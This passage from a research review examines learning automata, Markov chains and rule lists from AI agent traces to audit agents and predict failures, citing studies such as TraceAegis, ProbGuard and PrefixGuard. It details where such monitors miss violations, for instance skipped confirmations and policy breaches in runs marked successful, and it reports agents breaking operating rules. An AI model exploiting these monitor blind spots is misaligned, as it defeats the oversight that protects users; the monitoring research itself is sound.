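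The detector worked in its first version for three of nine new behaviours and after revision for five more. In a sample of 100 finished test cases built from new and existing detectors, two human annotators both confirmed the behaviour in 84. These checks cover only what the detectors found, so they don't measure how many cases the detectors missed. The method also starts from a description rather than a set of labels, so the user must already know what to look for.

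### How well models handle automata on their own

How much the program has to correct depends on the model's own skill. Shelat, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memorization*, asked three models to build DFAs from descriptions or regular expressions. They used 90 problems with published solutions and 180 new ones:

| Model | Published problems | New problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 21% |
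| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 85% | 29% |
| Grok-4.1-fast-reasoning | 90% | 59% |

All three could build an automaton for "the third-to-last letter is a", but none could build one for "the fourth-to-last letter is a, and bb never comes before an a". Shelat and colleagues attribute the gap to memorisation. Memorisation is probably part of the explanation, but the new problems were also difficult. The researchers rated 74 of the 180 as hard, a category in which the smallest DFA typically has 13 or more states.

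When shown strings that their automata got wrong, the models corrected most of their errors on easy problems. On hard problems, between 39 and 54 percent of the wrong automata stayed wrong even after further hints that pointed out the mistake. The models often repaired one part of an automaton without keeping the rest consistent, which is a good reason to check every revision against the entire sample.

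Newer models seem to do much better, though the evidence comes from a different task. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.4 found 71 to 90 percent of the simple targets of nesting depth one to three from random examples alone at its highest reasoning setting, but only 14 to 38 percent at its medium setting. With counterexamples, the highest setting reached 85.7 percent at depth four, compared with 38.1 percent for gpt-oss-120b. Shelat and colleagues' scores are therefore weak evidence of what the best current models can do with more time to reason.

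Even a capable model is a poor choice for the checking step. In *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy*, Dong, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models from 2024 and 2025 tasks that included working through an automaton step by step. On the tasks about regular languages, the ones DFAs can recognise, the best model got every part of the answer right only 41.7 percent of the time. Newer models would surely score higher, but the models Dong and colleagues timed took between 10 and 88 seconds per task on average, while an ordinary program took less than a millisecond and made no mistakes.

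### Rules in plain language

Some rules are hard to express in any small alphabet. For example, "Send the patient to a department that fits the symptoms" depends on what the words mean. A language model can write such a rule, but checking whether a run obeys it also requires a language model.

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) learns rules of this kind from normal runs only. A program first arranges an agent's tools in levels according to the order in which the agent calls them in these runs, and cuts each run into short units. For a clinic's agent, one unit might be looking up the symptom, analysing the description and recommending orthopaedics. A language model then writes a condition for each unit and combines units that use the same tools, which gives rules such as "knee pain or arm pain leads to orthopaedics". For a new run, the system checks whether each unit has occurred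 before. If so, a model judges whether the condition holds.

On simulated agents for a clinic and a purchasing department, the method classified 75 to 97 percent of runs correctly, depending on the scenario and the model. Without the learned rules, the same models classified 62 to 88 percent correctly. With DeepSeek-V3 on the clinic runs, removing the written conditions lowered accuracy from 96.5 to 90.7 percent, while removing the mechanical division into units lowered it to 70.8 percent, so the division contributed more than the conditions. In a trial at a technology company, the system detected 132 of 140 planted disturbances in the order of an agent's steps.

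False alarms would be a problem in practice. The reported figures for DeepSeek-V3 on the clinic runs imply that half of the test runs were abnormal and that about 3 percent of the normal runs raised an alarm. If only one run in a hundred were abnormal, roughly three in four alarms would be false.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) starts from labels, in the form of pairs of answers in which somebody has marked the better one. It looks for a list of at most n principles that lets a language model reproduce as many of these choices as possible. This resembles the search for the n-state automaton with the fewest disagreements, with principles in place of states. The algorithm has a model suggest principles for each pair, groups similar suggestions and keeps one from each group. It then tests how often each principle points to the preferred answer, and returns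 the best n.

A model's choices may already match the annotators' without any principles, in which case a high score would show little about the principles. Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed all the labels in one dataset. Without principles, GPT-4o matched 27 percent of the reversed labels. With principles learned from 65 pairs, it matched 66 percent of the labels on new pairs. In a larger version of the experiment, the figures were 34 and 61 percent.

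Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, repeated this with six models on three datasets and up to 30 principles per list. The lists recovered about 65 percent of the labels on new pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Rules about deleting files might well do better, because preferences between two reasonable answers are partly a matter of taste.

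More generally, a list of principles doesn't determine a verdict. Clifford and colleagues applied the same lists in two ways. A model either read the whole list and chose an answer, or applied each principle separately and let the majority decide. The two methods agreed on only 73 percent of pairs. Rewriting weak principles using examples where they failed raised agreement to 78 percent but hardly improved accuracy. When different models considered a principle relevant, they agreed on which answer it favoured about 73 percent of the time. Even the same model, asked twice, gave the same answer only about 80 percent of the time.

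Guessing and checking loses its advantage when the rules are written in natural language. A program can confirm that an automaton is consistent with a sample, but whether "ask before any risky deletion" is consistent depends on which model decides what is risky, and the same model may decide differently at different times. A short list of rules can also be more complicated than it looks, because the model that applies it supplies exceptions and priorities that the list leaves out.

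An auditor can recover much of the lost certainty by having the model judge each step only once, recording whether each principle applies and whether the agent followed it. A program can then treat these records as symbols and check any rule over them exactly. Some of these rules can be written as compact automata. Clifford and colleagues prove that a decision tree for the majority vote of 29 principles needs at least 16,384 leaves, but an automaton that reads the votes one at a time needs at most 59 states, one for each possible lead. The check is still only as reliable as the recorded judgements, so the auditor should have the model label some transcripts twice and drop or rewrite any principle whose labels often change.

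## Automata extracted from the traces of AI agents

Most of the learners described so far were tested on random automata, generated formulas or conventional software. Two studies from 2026 tested automata on large collections of agent traces. In August, Cho and colleagues extracted automata from twelve public datasets, but used the success and failure labels only afterwards, to train a separate classifier. In September, Huang and colleagues used the labels to build the automaton itself.

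### One state per activity

The twelve datasets contain between 184 and 8,337 runs each. They cover coding, web browsing, desktop and phone control, customer service and teams of agents, and one of them, ATBench, labels runs as safe or unsafe. Cho and colleagues built each automaton from 80 percent of the runs and tested it on the other 20 percent. They call the symbols in their traces activities. The construction has three steps:

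1. Build the prefix tree of all the training traces, successful and failed alike, without labels.
2. Merge all tree states whose incoming arrow has the same symbol.
3. Delete any arrow that the training traces used only once, unless it is the only way out of its state.

The resulting automaton has one state for each activity plus a start state. In process mining it is called a directly-follows graph, because it records which activities directly follow which others. For a fixed alphabet, the time needed to build it is proportional to the amount of data, and in practice it took 1 to 110 milliseconds.

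Suppose the file agent's log contains many copies of the good traces cod and cdo. The method gives four states, and a dash marks a missing arrow:

| Last activity | on c | on d | on o |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (start) | c | – | – |
| c | – | d | o |
| d | – | – | o |
| o | – | d | – |

Every state accepts, so the automaton rejects a trace only when its current state has no arrow for the next symbol. *Replay fitness* is the share of a trace's symbols that the automaton reads before this happens, averaged over all traces. For example, the share for cddo is 2/4, because there is no arrow for a second d right after the first.

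The automata had 7 to 43 states, and their fitness on the test runs was at least 0.997 on every dataset. The method always returns one state more than the number of activities, so the small size is not evidence about the agents. The high fitness means that nearly every pair of neighbouring activities in the test runs had already occurred in the training runs.

A machine that accepts everything would also have perfect fitness, so Cho and colleagues checked what the automata exclude. On the datasets they tested, the automata rejected every random trace and at least 99.9 percent of real traces whose steps had been shuffled. Long traces make this test fairly easy to pass. The automaton for the coding agent SWE-agent has about 51 of 600 possible arrows, so a long random sequence almost always reaches a missing one. Smaller changes were harder to detect. When one step was deleted from a real trace,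 which is how a skipped confirmation would appear, the automaton for telecom customer service rejected the altered trace only 61 percent of the time.

Much of the structure in these automata may come from the software around the model. On three customer-service suites, a single automaton built from the runs of four language models replayed each model's runs perfectly. In the airline suite, only a message from the user can follow a text message from the agent. An auditor reading such an automaton learns the order of turns and tool calls that the system allows, but less about how the models differ.

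### Why the standard learners did badly

Cho and colleagues compared their method with several learners, including three that appeared in earlier sections. The table gives the number of states for five datasets:

| Dataset | Last-activity merging | Alergia | RPNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web (web browsing) | 8 | 8 | 476 |
| ATBench (safety) | 15 | 15 | 899 |
| WebArena (web browsing) | 25 | 149 | 382 |
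| SWE-agent (coding) | 25 | 35 | 59,510 |
| τ²-Bench telecom (customer service) | 43 | 75 | 63,897 |

Alergia matched the new method's fitness but needed up to six times as many states. EDSM produced a single-state automaton that accepts everything. RPNI hit a two-minute time limit on most datasets, and its automata generalised poorly, with a fitness of only 0.491 on new runs in the telecom data.

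These results provide little evidence of how RPNI and EDSM would perform on labelled traces, because neither algorithm received any bad traces. Both use conflicts between good and bad traces to decide which states to keep apart. If every trace is good, the smallest consistent DFA has one state and accepts everything. EDSM returned this DFA, which correctly solves the minimum consistent DFA problem but is useless. The version of RPNI described earlier would have returned it too, because there were no bad traces to block a merger. The RPNI implementation in this comparison apparently merged very few states, so its output was close to a prefix tree.

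### Predicting which runs fail

Nine of the datasets have usable labels. Cho and colleagues left out a tenth labelled dataset, GUI-Odyssey, because its traces end in a symbol that records whether the episode was completed. A two-state automaton could predict those labels perfectly by reading the last symbol, but it would not explain why runs fail.

Replay fitness was no better than chance at predicting failure, because failed runs mostly used the same arrows as successful ones. The researchers used replay to compute features for each state instead, such as how often the run visited it, how long the messages there were and how many errors occurred. They added measures of how surprising the run's steps were, given the usual frequencies. They then trained a classifier made of 200 small decision trees on the labelled runs to predict failure from these features.

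They measured the predictions by *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Unlike accuracy, AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold for calling a run bad.

The first column of results below is for this classifier. The second is for a much simpler one that uses only a trace's length and the variety of its activities. The third adds features that compare what usually follows each activity in successful and failed runs. All scores are for test runs.

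| Dataset | 200 trees, all features | Length and variety | With label-aware features |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench telecom | 0.941 | 0.725 | 0.857 |
| WebArena | 0.903 | 0.718 | 0.773 |
| ATBench | 0.894 | 0.555 | 0.703 |
| AgentNet (desktop) | 0.890 | 0.724 | 0.724 |
| τ²-Bench airline | 0.864 | 0.625 | 0.777 |
| SWE-agent | 0.799 | 0.690 | 0.689 |
| τ²-Bench retail | 0.779 | 0.596 | 0.660 |
| OSWorld (desktop) | 0.774 | 0.770 | 0.778 |
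| SWE-smith (coding) | 0.703 | 0.695 | 0.702 |

The scores in the first column are good on several datasets, including the one with safety labels, but the rule that produces them is no longer compact. An auditor can read a 25-state automaton, but 200 trees of depth three have up to 1,600 leaves. On OSWorld and SWE-smith, the method barely improves on the scores from length and variety alone.

The automaton's own contribution is also doubtful. Its state is just the last activity, so "the error rate in the edit state" is the error rate of edit steps, which anyone can calculate without an automaton. In a separate comparison on SWE-agent, Cho and colleagues found that the same simple type of classifier scored 0.813 with the per-state features and 0.793 with features of the symbol sequence alone. Even this small gain may come from message lengths and error rates, which only the per-state features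 include.

The label-aware features in the last column raised the score by up to 0.152, on the airline data, but did not improve it on SWE-agent or AgentNet. Cho and colleagues tried a second label-aware variant, which groups activities into a few larger states by how the activities relate to success. It raised the average score on eight datasets from 0.679 to 0.722, with the largest gain, 0.143, on ATBench. Both variants pass their features to a classifier, so neither produces an automaton that accepts good runs and rejects bad ones.

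Some of the features are informative on their own. Failed SWE-agent runs returned to earlier states about twice as often as successful ones (54.8 times per run against 25.3). On WebArena the relationship was reversed (6.4 times per failed run against 9.9 per successful run). Frequent repetition is therefore a reasonable sign of failure for SWE-agent but a misleading one on WebArena.

### A monitor with two rules

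Cho and colleagues tested one predictor short enough to read. It monitors a run in progress and raises an alarm based on two thresholds, one for how much the run cycles through states and one for how many different states it has visited. On SWE-agent, it detected 95.5 percent of the failed runs, and 85.9 percent of its alarms were correct. On average, it raised the alarm 32 percent of the way through the run.

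These numbers are less impressive given that 84.3 percent of the test runs failed. *F1*, a common summary score, is the harmonic mean of the share of failures caught and the share of alarms that are correct. The monitor's F1 was 0.904, while flagging every run would have scored 0.914. On the airline data, the monitor scored 0.776, and the reported figures imply about 0.75 for flagging every run. On the retail data, it scored 0.409, below the roughly 0.49 from flagging every run.

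A stricter rule that uses only the cycling threshold is more useful. With the threshold at 0.917, the rule caught 38.9 percent of the failures on SWE-agent, and 95.6 percent of its alarms were correct. At 0.957 it caught only 38 of the 337 failed runs but raised no false alarms. If the alarms had been random, the chance of all 38 being correct would have been about 0.2 percent. So a one-line rule reliably identifies some of this agent's failures, though it misses most of them.

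### What the last activity leaves out

Because each state stands for one activity, the automaton predicts the next step no better than a table of consecutive activity pairs. Cho and colleagues confirmed that the two methods' predictions agree almost exactly on all twelve datasets. Such a table is often enough for prediction. For SWE-agent, uncertainty about the next activity falls from 2.16 bits to 1.06 once the last activity is known, and to 0.80 once the last two are known.

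The probabilities also help language models. On the retail data, GPT-4.1-mini predicted the next activity correctly 27.6 percent of the time when given only the run so far. Its accuracy rose to 65.1 percent when the prompt also included the usual continuations from the current state, but only to 52.2 percent when it included a description of the whole automaton.

The file agent's rule, however, depends on more than the last activity. The automaton in the first table of this section came from the good traces cod and cdo. It also accepts cdod, in which the user confirms once and the agent deletes twice, because it has arrows from the start to c, from c to d, from d to o and from o back to d. The three-state automaton from the beginning rejects cdod because the first deletion used up the confirmation.

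More data can't fix this. Any automaton of this kind that accepts cod must allow d after o, and one that accepts cdo must allow o after d. Together with the other arrows in those two traces, this is enough to accept cdod. Remembering the last k activities doesn't help either, however large k is. If k ordinary steps come just before a deletion, the last k symbols are all o, whether or not an earlier deletion has already used up the confirmation. The three-state automaton is smaller than the four-state one but avoids this problem, because its states track whether a confirmation is still unused rather than which symbols came last.

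This is consistent with the good scores for predicting failure, because a run can be statistically suspicious without breaking any rule, and a run that does break one can look ordinary. Cho and colleagues also measured surprise from the last two activities instead of one, which lowered the average AUROC by 0.021. A longer history divides the same data among more contexts, so each estimate becomes less reliable.

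A further problem for auditors is that an automaton built from both failed and successful runs describes the agent's mistakes as well as its correct behaviour. If the log contains two runs with consecutive deletions, the automaton includes an arrow from d to d, and later runs of the same kind replay perfectly.

### Markov chains over states chosen by experts

An expert can supply the missing memory by choosing the facts that define each state. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) learns Markov chains whose states are combinations of facts that an expert considers relevant to safety. In its example of a household robot, the facts are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for too long. The expert also specifies which combinations are unsafe. The program counts how often one combination follows another in recorded runs and uses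 these counts to estimate the probability that the current run will stay safe.

They tested the method on an agent based on GPT-4o-mini that carried out tasks in a simulated household, with 30 recorded runs per task. If the estimated probability of staying safe fell below a threshold, the monitor either stopped the agent or warned it and let it reconsider:

| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
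|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop below 50% | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop below 90% | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn below 90% | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Stopping the agent at the strict threshold prevented nearly all unsafe behaviour but also most of the useful work. The warning was a much better compromise, since it removed about two thirds of the unsafe runs and kept four fifths of the completed tasks. The right threshold varies with the system. When Wang and colleagues applied the method to self-driving software that doesn't use a language model, a threshold of 30 percent gave no false alarms on safe drives, but one of 50 percent gave them on three quarters of those drives.

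Thirty runs are also far too few to guarantee accurate probabilities. Wang and colleagues calculated that household tasks would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs, depending on the task, for 95 percent confidence that the estimated probabilities are within ten percentage points of the true ones. The guarantee also assumes that the chosen facts include everything from the past that affects the future.

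For the file agent, an expert would naturally include the fact "the user has confirmed since the last deletion". With that fact and another recording whether a violation has occurred, the chain would have the same three states as the true rule. But an expert who knows to include the first fact has already written the rule, and only the probabilities remain to be learned. ProbGuard is therefore evidence that small state machines are useful for monitoring agents, but not that anyone can discover them from labelled traces.

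Cho and colleagues also compared ProbGuard with their own method on five datasets. No expert had chosen facts for these datasets, so they used the last activity as the state. ProbGuard's AUROC averaged 0.641, even though they kept the best of 20 configurations for each dataset, while their method's averaged 0.817. Both methods had essentially the same states, so the difference must come mainly from the extra features and the classifier.

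Two other projects model agents in a similar way. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) represents a run as a Markov chain that ends in success or failure, and checks whether the chain fits the traces before using it to estimate reliability. *SafetyDrift* (2026) labels every step of 357 runs with a safety state. Fixed rules about tools and file sensitivity label 85 percent of the steps, and a language model labels the rest. The labelling doesn't account for the content of an action, so it doesn't distinguish an email that contains private details from one where the agent removed them before sending.

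### Automata learned from success and failure

Huang and colleagues' PrefixGuard comes closest to a direct test. Its symbols are the 16 or 32 event types that its neural network learns, and its data are 62,227 runs from four benchmarks.

The labels apply to the beginnings of runs. A beginning is labelled "at risk" if the run fails within a chosen number of further steps, such as three. The learner builds a prefix tree and merges two states if their shares of at-risk beginnings are similar, allowing for chance, and if the same holds for the states that follow. One contrary label therefore doesn't prevent a merger. Building a DFA took between 0.07 and 16 seconds.

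The next table gives the results for a three-step horizon, scored by the area under the precision–recall curve. Random guessing would score about the share of beginnings that are at risk. The last two columns are for DFAs with at most 8 or 64 states, which Huang and colleagues trained directly by gradual adjustment, as neural networks are trained.

| Benchmark | Guessing | Neural network | Merged DFA (average states) | Trained DFA, 8 states | Trained DFA, up to 64 |
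|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 0.298 | 0.836 | 0.776 (24) | 0.776 | 0.798 |
| τ²-Bench | 0.087 | 0.699 | 0.638 (14) | 0.487 | 0.535 |
| SkillsBench | 0.087 | 0.591 | 0.506 (10) | 0.417 | 0.426 |
| TerminalBench | 0.070 | 0.556 | 0.398 (18) | 0.318 | 0.359 |

Compact automata thus predict failure far better than chance on new runs. They score more than a quarter below the network on TerminalBench, but less than a tenth below it on WebArena and τ²-Bench. RPNI, this time given labels, produced larger automata and took longer. It also scored lower on every benchmark except WebArena, where the differences were small. RPNI has to match every label it is given. When the same beginning had conflicting labels, Huang and colleagues gave it the majority label, which can easily be an accident if the majority is only one or two runs.

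A DFA that ranks runs well may still work poorly as an alarm. With only a few states, many successful runs pass through the state with the highest risk, so raising an alarm there exceeds the limit on false alarms. When Huang and colleagues set thresholds for a 10 percent false-alarm rate, 25 of the 48 directly trained DFAs never raised an alarm on the test runs. On SkillsBench, the merged DFAs caught 39 percent of the failed runs on average, compared with 74 percent for the network.

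The test runs also used tasks that appeared in training. Huang and colleagues did not measure performance on unseen tasks or agents, and an auditor would need that measurement before relying on the automaton after an update.

### Rules that outcome labels don't reveal

Huang and colleagues found that a short handwritten rule could improve a learned automaton. The rule requires the agent to read something between any two changes it makes. Its automaton has the same three states as the file agent's, with reading in place of confirming and changing in place of deleting, except that the first change doesn't need a read before it. They ran it alongside a DFA learned from τ²-Bench. One state of the DFA, with an estimated failure risk of 13.8 percent, merged histories that the rule separates into three groups. The risk was 9.8 percent if the agent was free to make a change, 15.8 percent if it still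 had to read first, and 30.8 percent if it had already broken the rule. Adding the rule raised the DFA's overall score from 0.457 to 0.510.

The labels may be part of the problem. Huang and colleagues also wrote five rules based on a simulated shop's policies and checked them on 359 customer-service runs. Of the 265 runs that the benchmark had marked as successful, 21 broke at least one rule, as did 19 of the 94 failed runs. The most frequently broken rule concerned operations that an order's status no longer permitted. Twelve successful runs and 11 failed runs broke it, so a learner given only success and failure labels would have little basis for rejecting this behaviour. To learn the shop's policy from traces, an auditor would need labels that record whether each run complied with it.

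Liu and colleagues' TraceAegis avoids some of this difficulty by learning only from normal runs. But somebody still has to check that those runs contain no violations, and a legitimate but unusual order of tool calls will look abnormal.

### How much better search could help

An experiment by Huang and colleagues on SkillsBench roughly separates two sources of the DFA's lost accuracy. At the three-step horizon, the neural network scored 0.591 when each step could belong partly to several event types, and 0.556 when each step had to belong to a single type, as a DFA requires. The merged DFA scored 0.506 on the same symbols. So about 0.035 of the loss came from limiting each step to one type, and 0.050 from replacing the network with a small automaton.

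NP-hardness could explain only some of that second part. The merging is greedy, so the learner may have missed a better ten-state DFA. Allowing more states probably wouldn't help, since on SkillsBench the directly trained DFAs scored almost the same with 64 states as with eight. No published study appears to have searched agent traces for a provably smallest or most accurate automaton, so nobody knows how much an exact search would gain. With thousands of long runs and many conflicting labels, the problem is much larger than those exact solvers have handled.

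These results therefore bear mainly on premise 1, that extracting a compact rule means solving the minimum consistent DFA problem. Cho and colleagues used no bad traces in their construction, so the problem had a trivial solution that they didn't want. For Huang and colleagues, it probably had no solution. Their more than 7,500 training runs from τ²-Bench each begin with one of at most 16 symbols. If the label is eventual failure, some of these one-symbol beginnings have both labels unless the first step alone decides the outcome, and no automaton can be consistent with both. Both groups still obtained small automata within seconds, and Huang and colleagues' automata predicted failures on new runs, although less accurately than a neural network. Neither group needed an exact solution, so premise 3 remains largely untested on agent traces.
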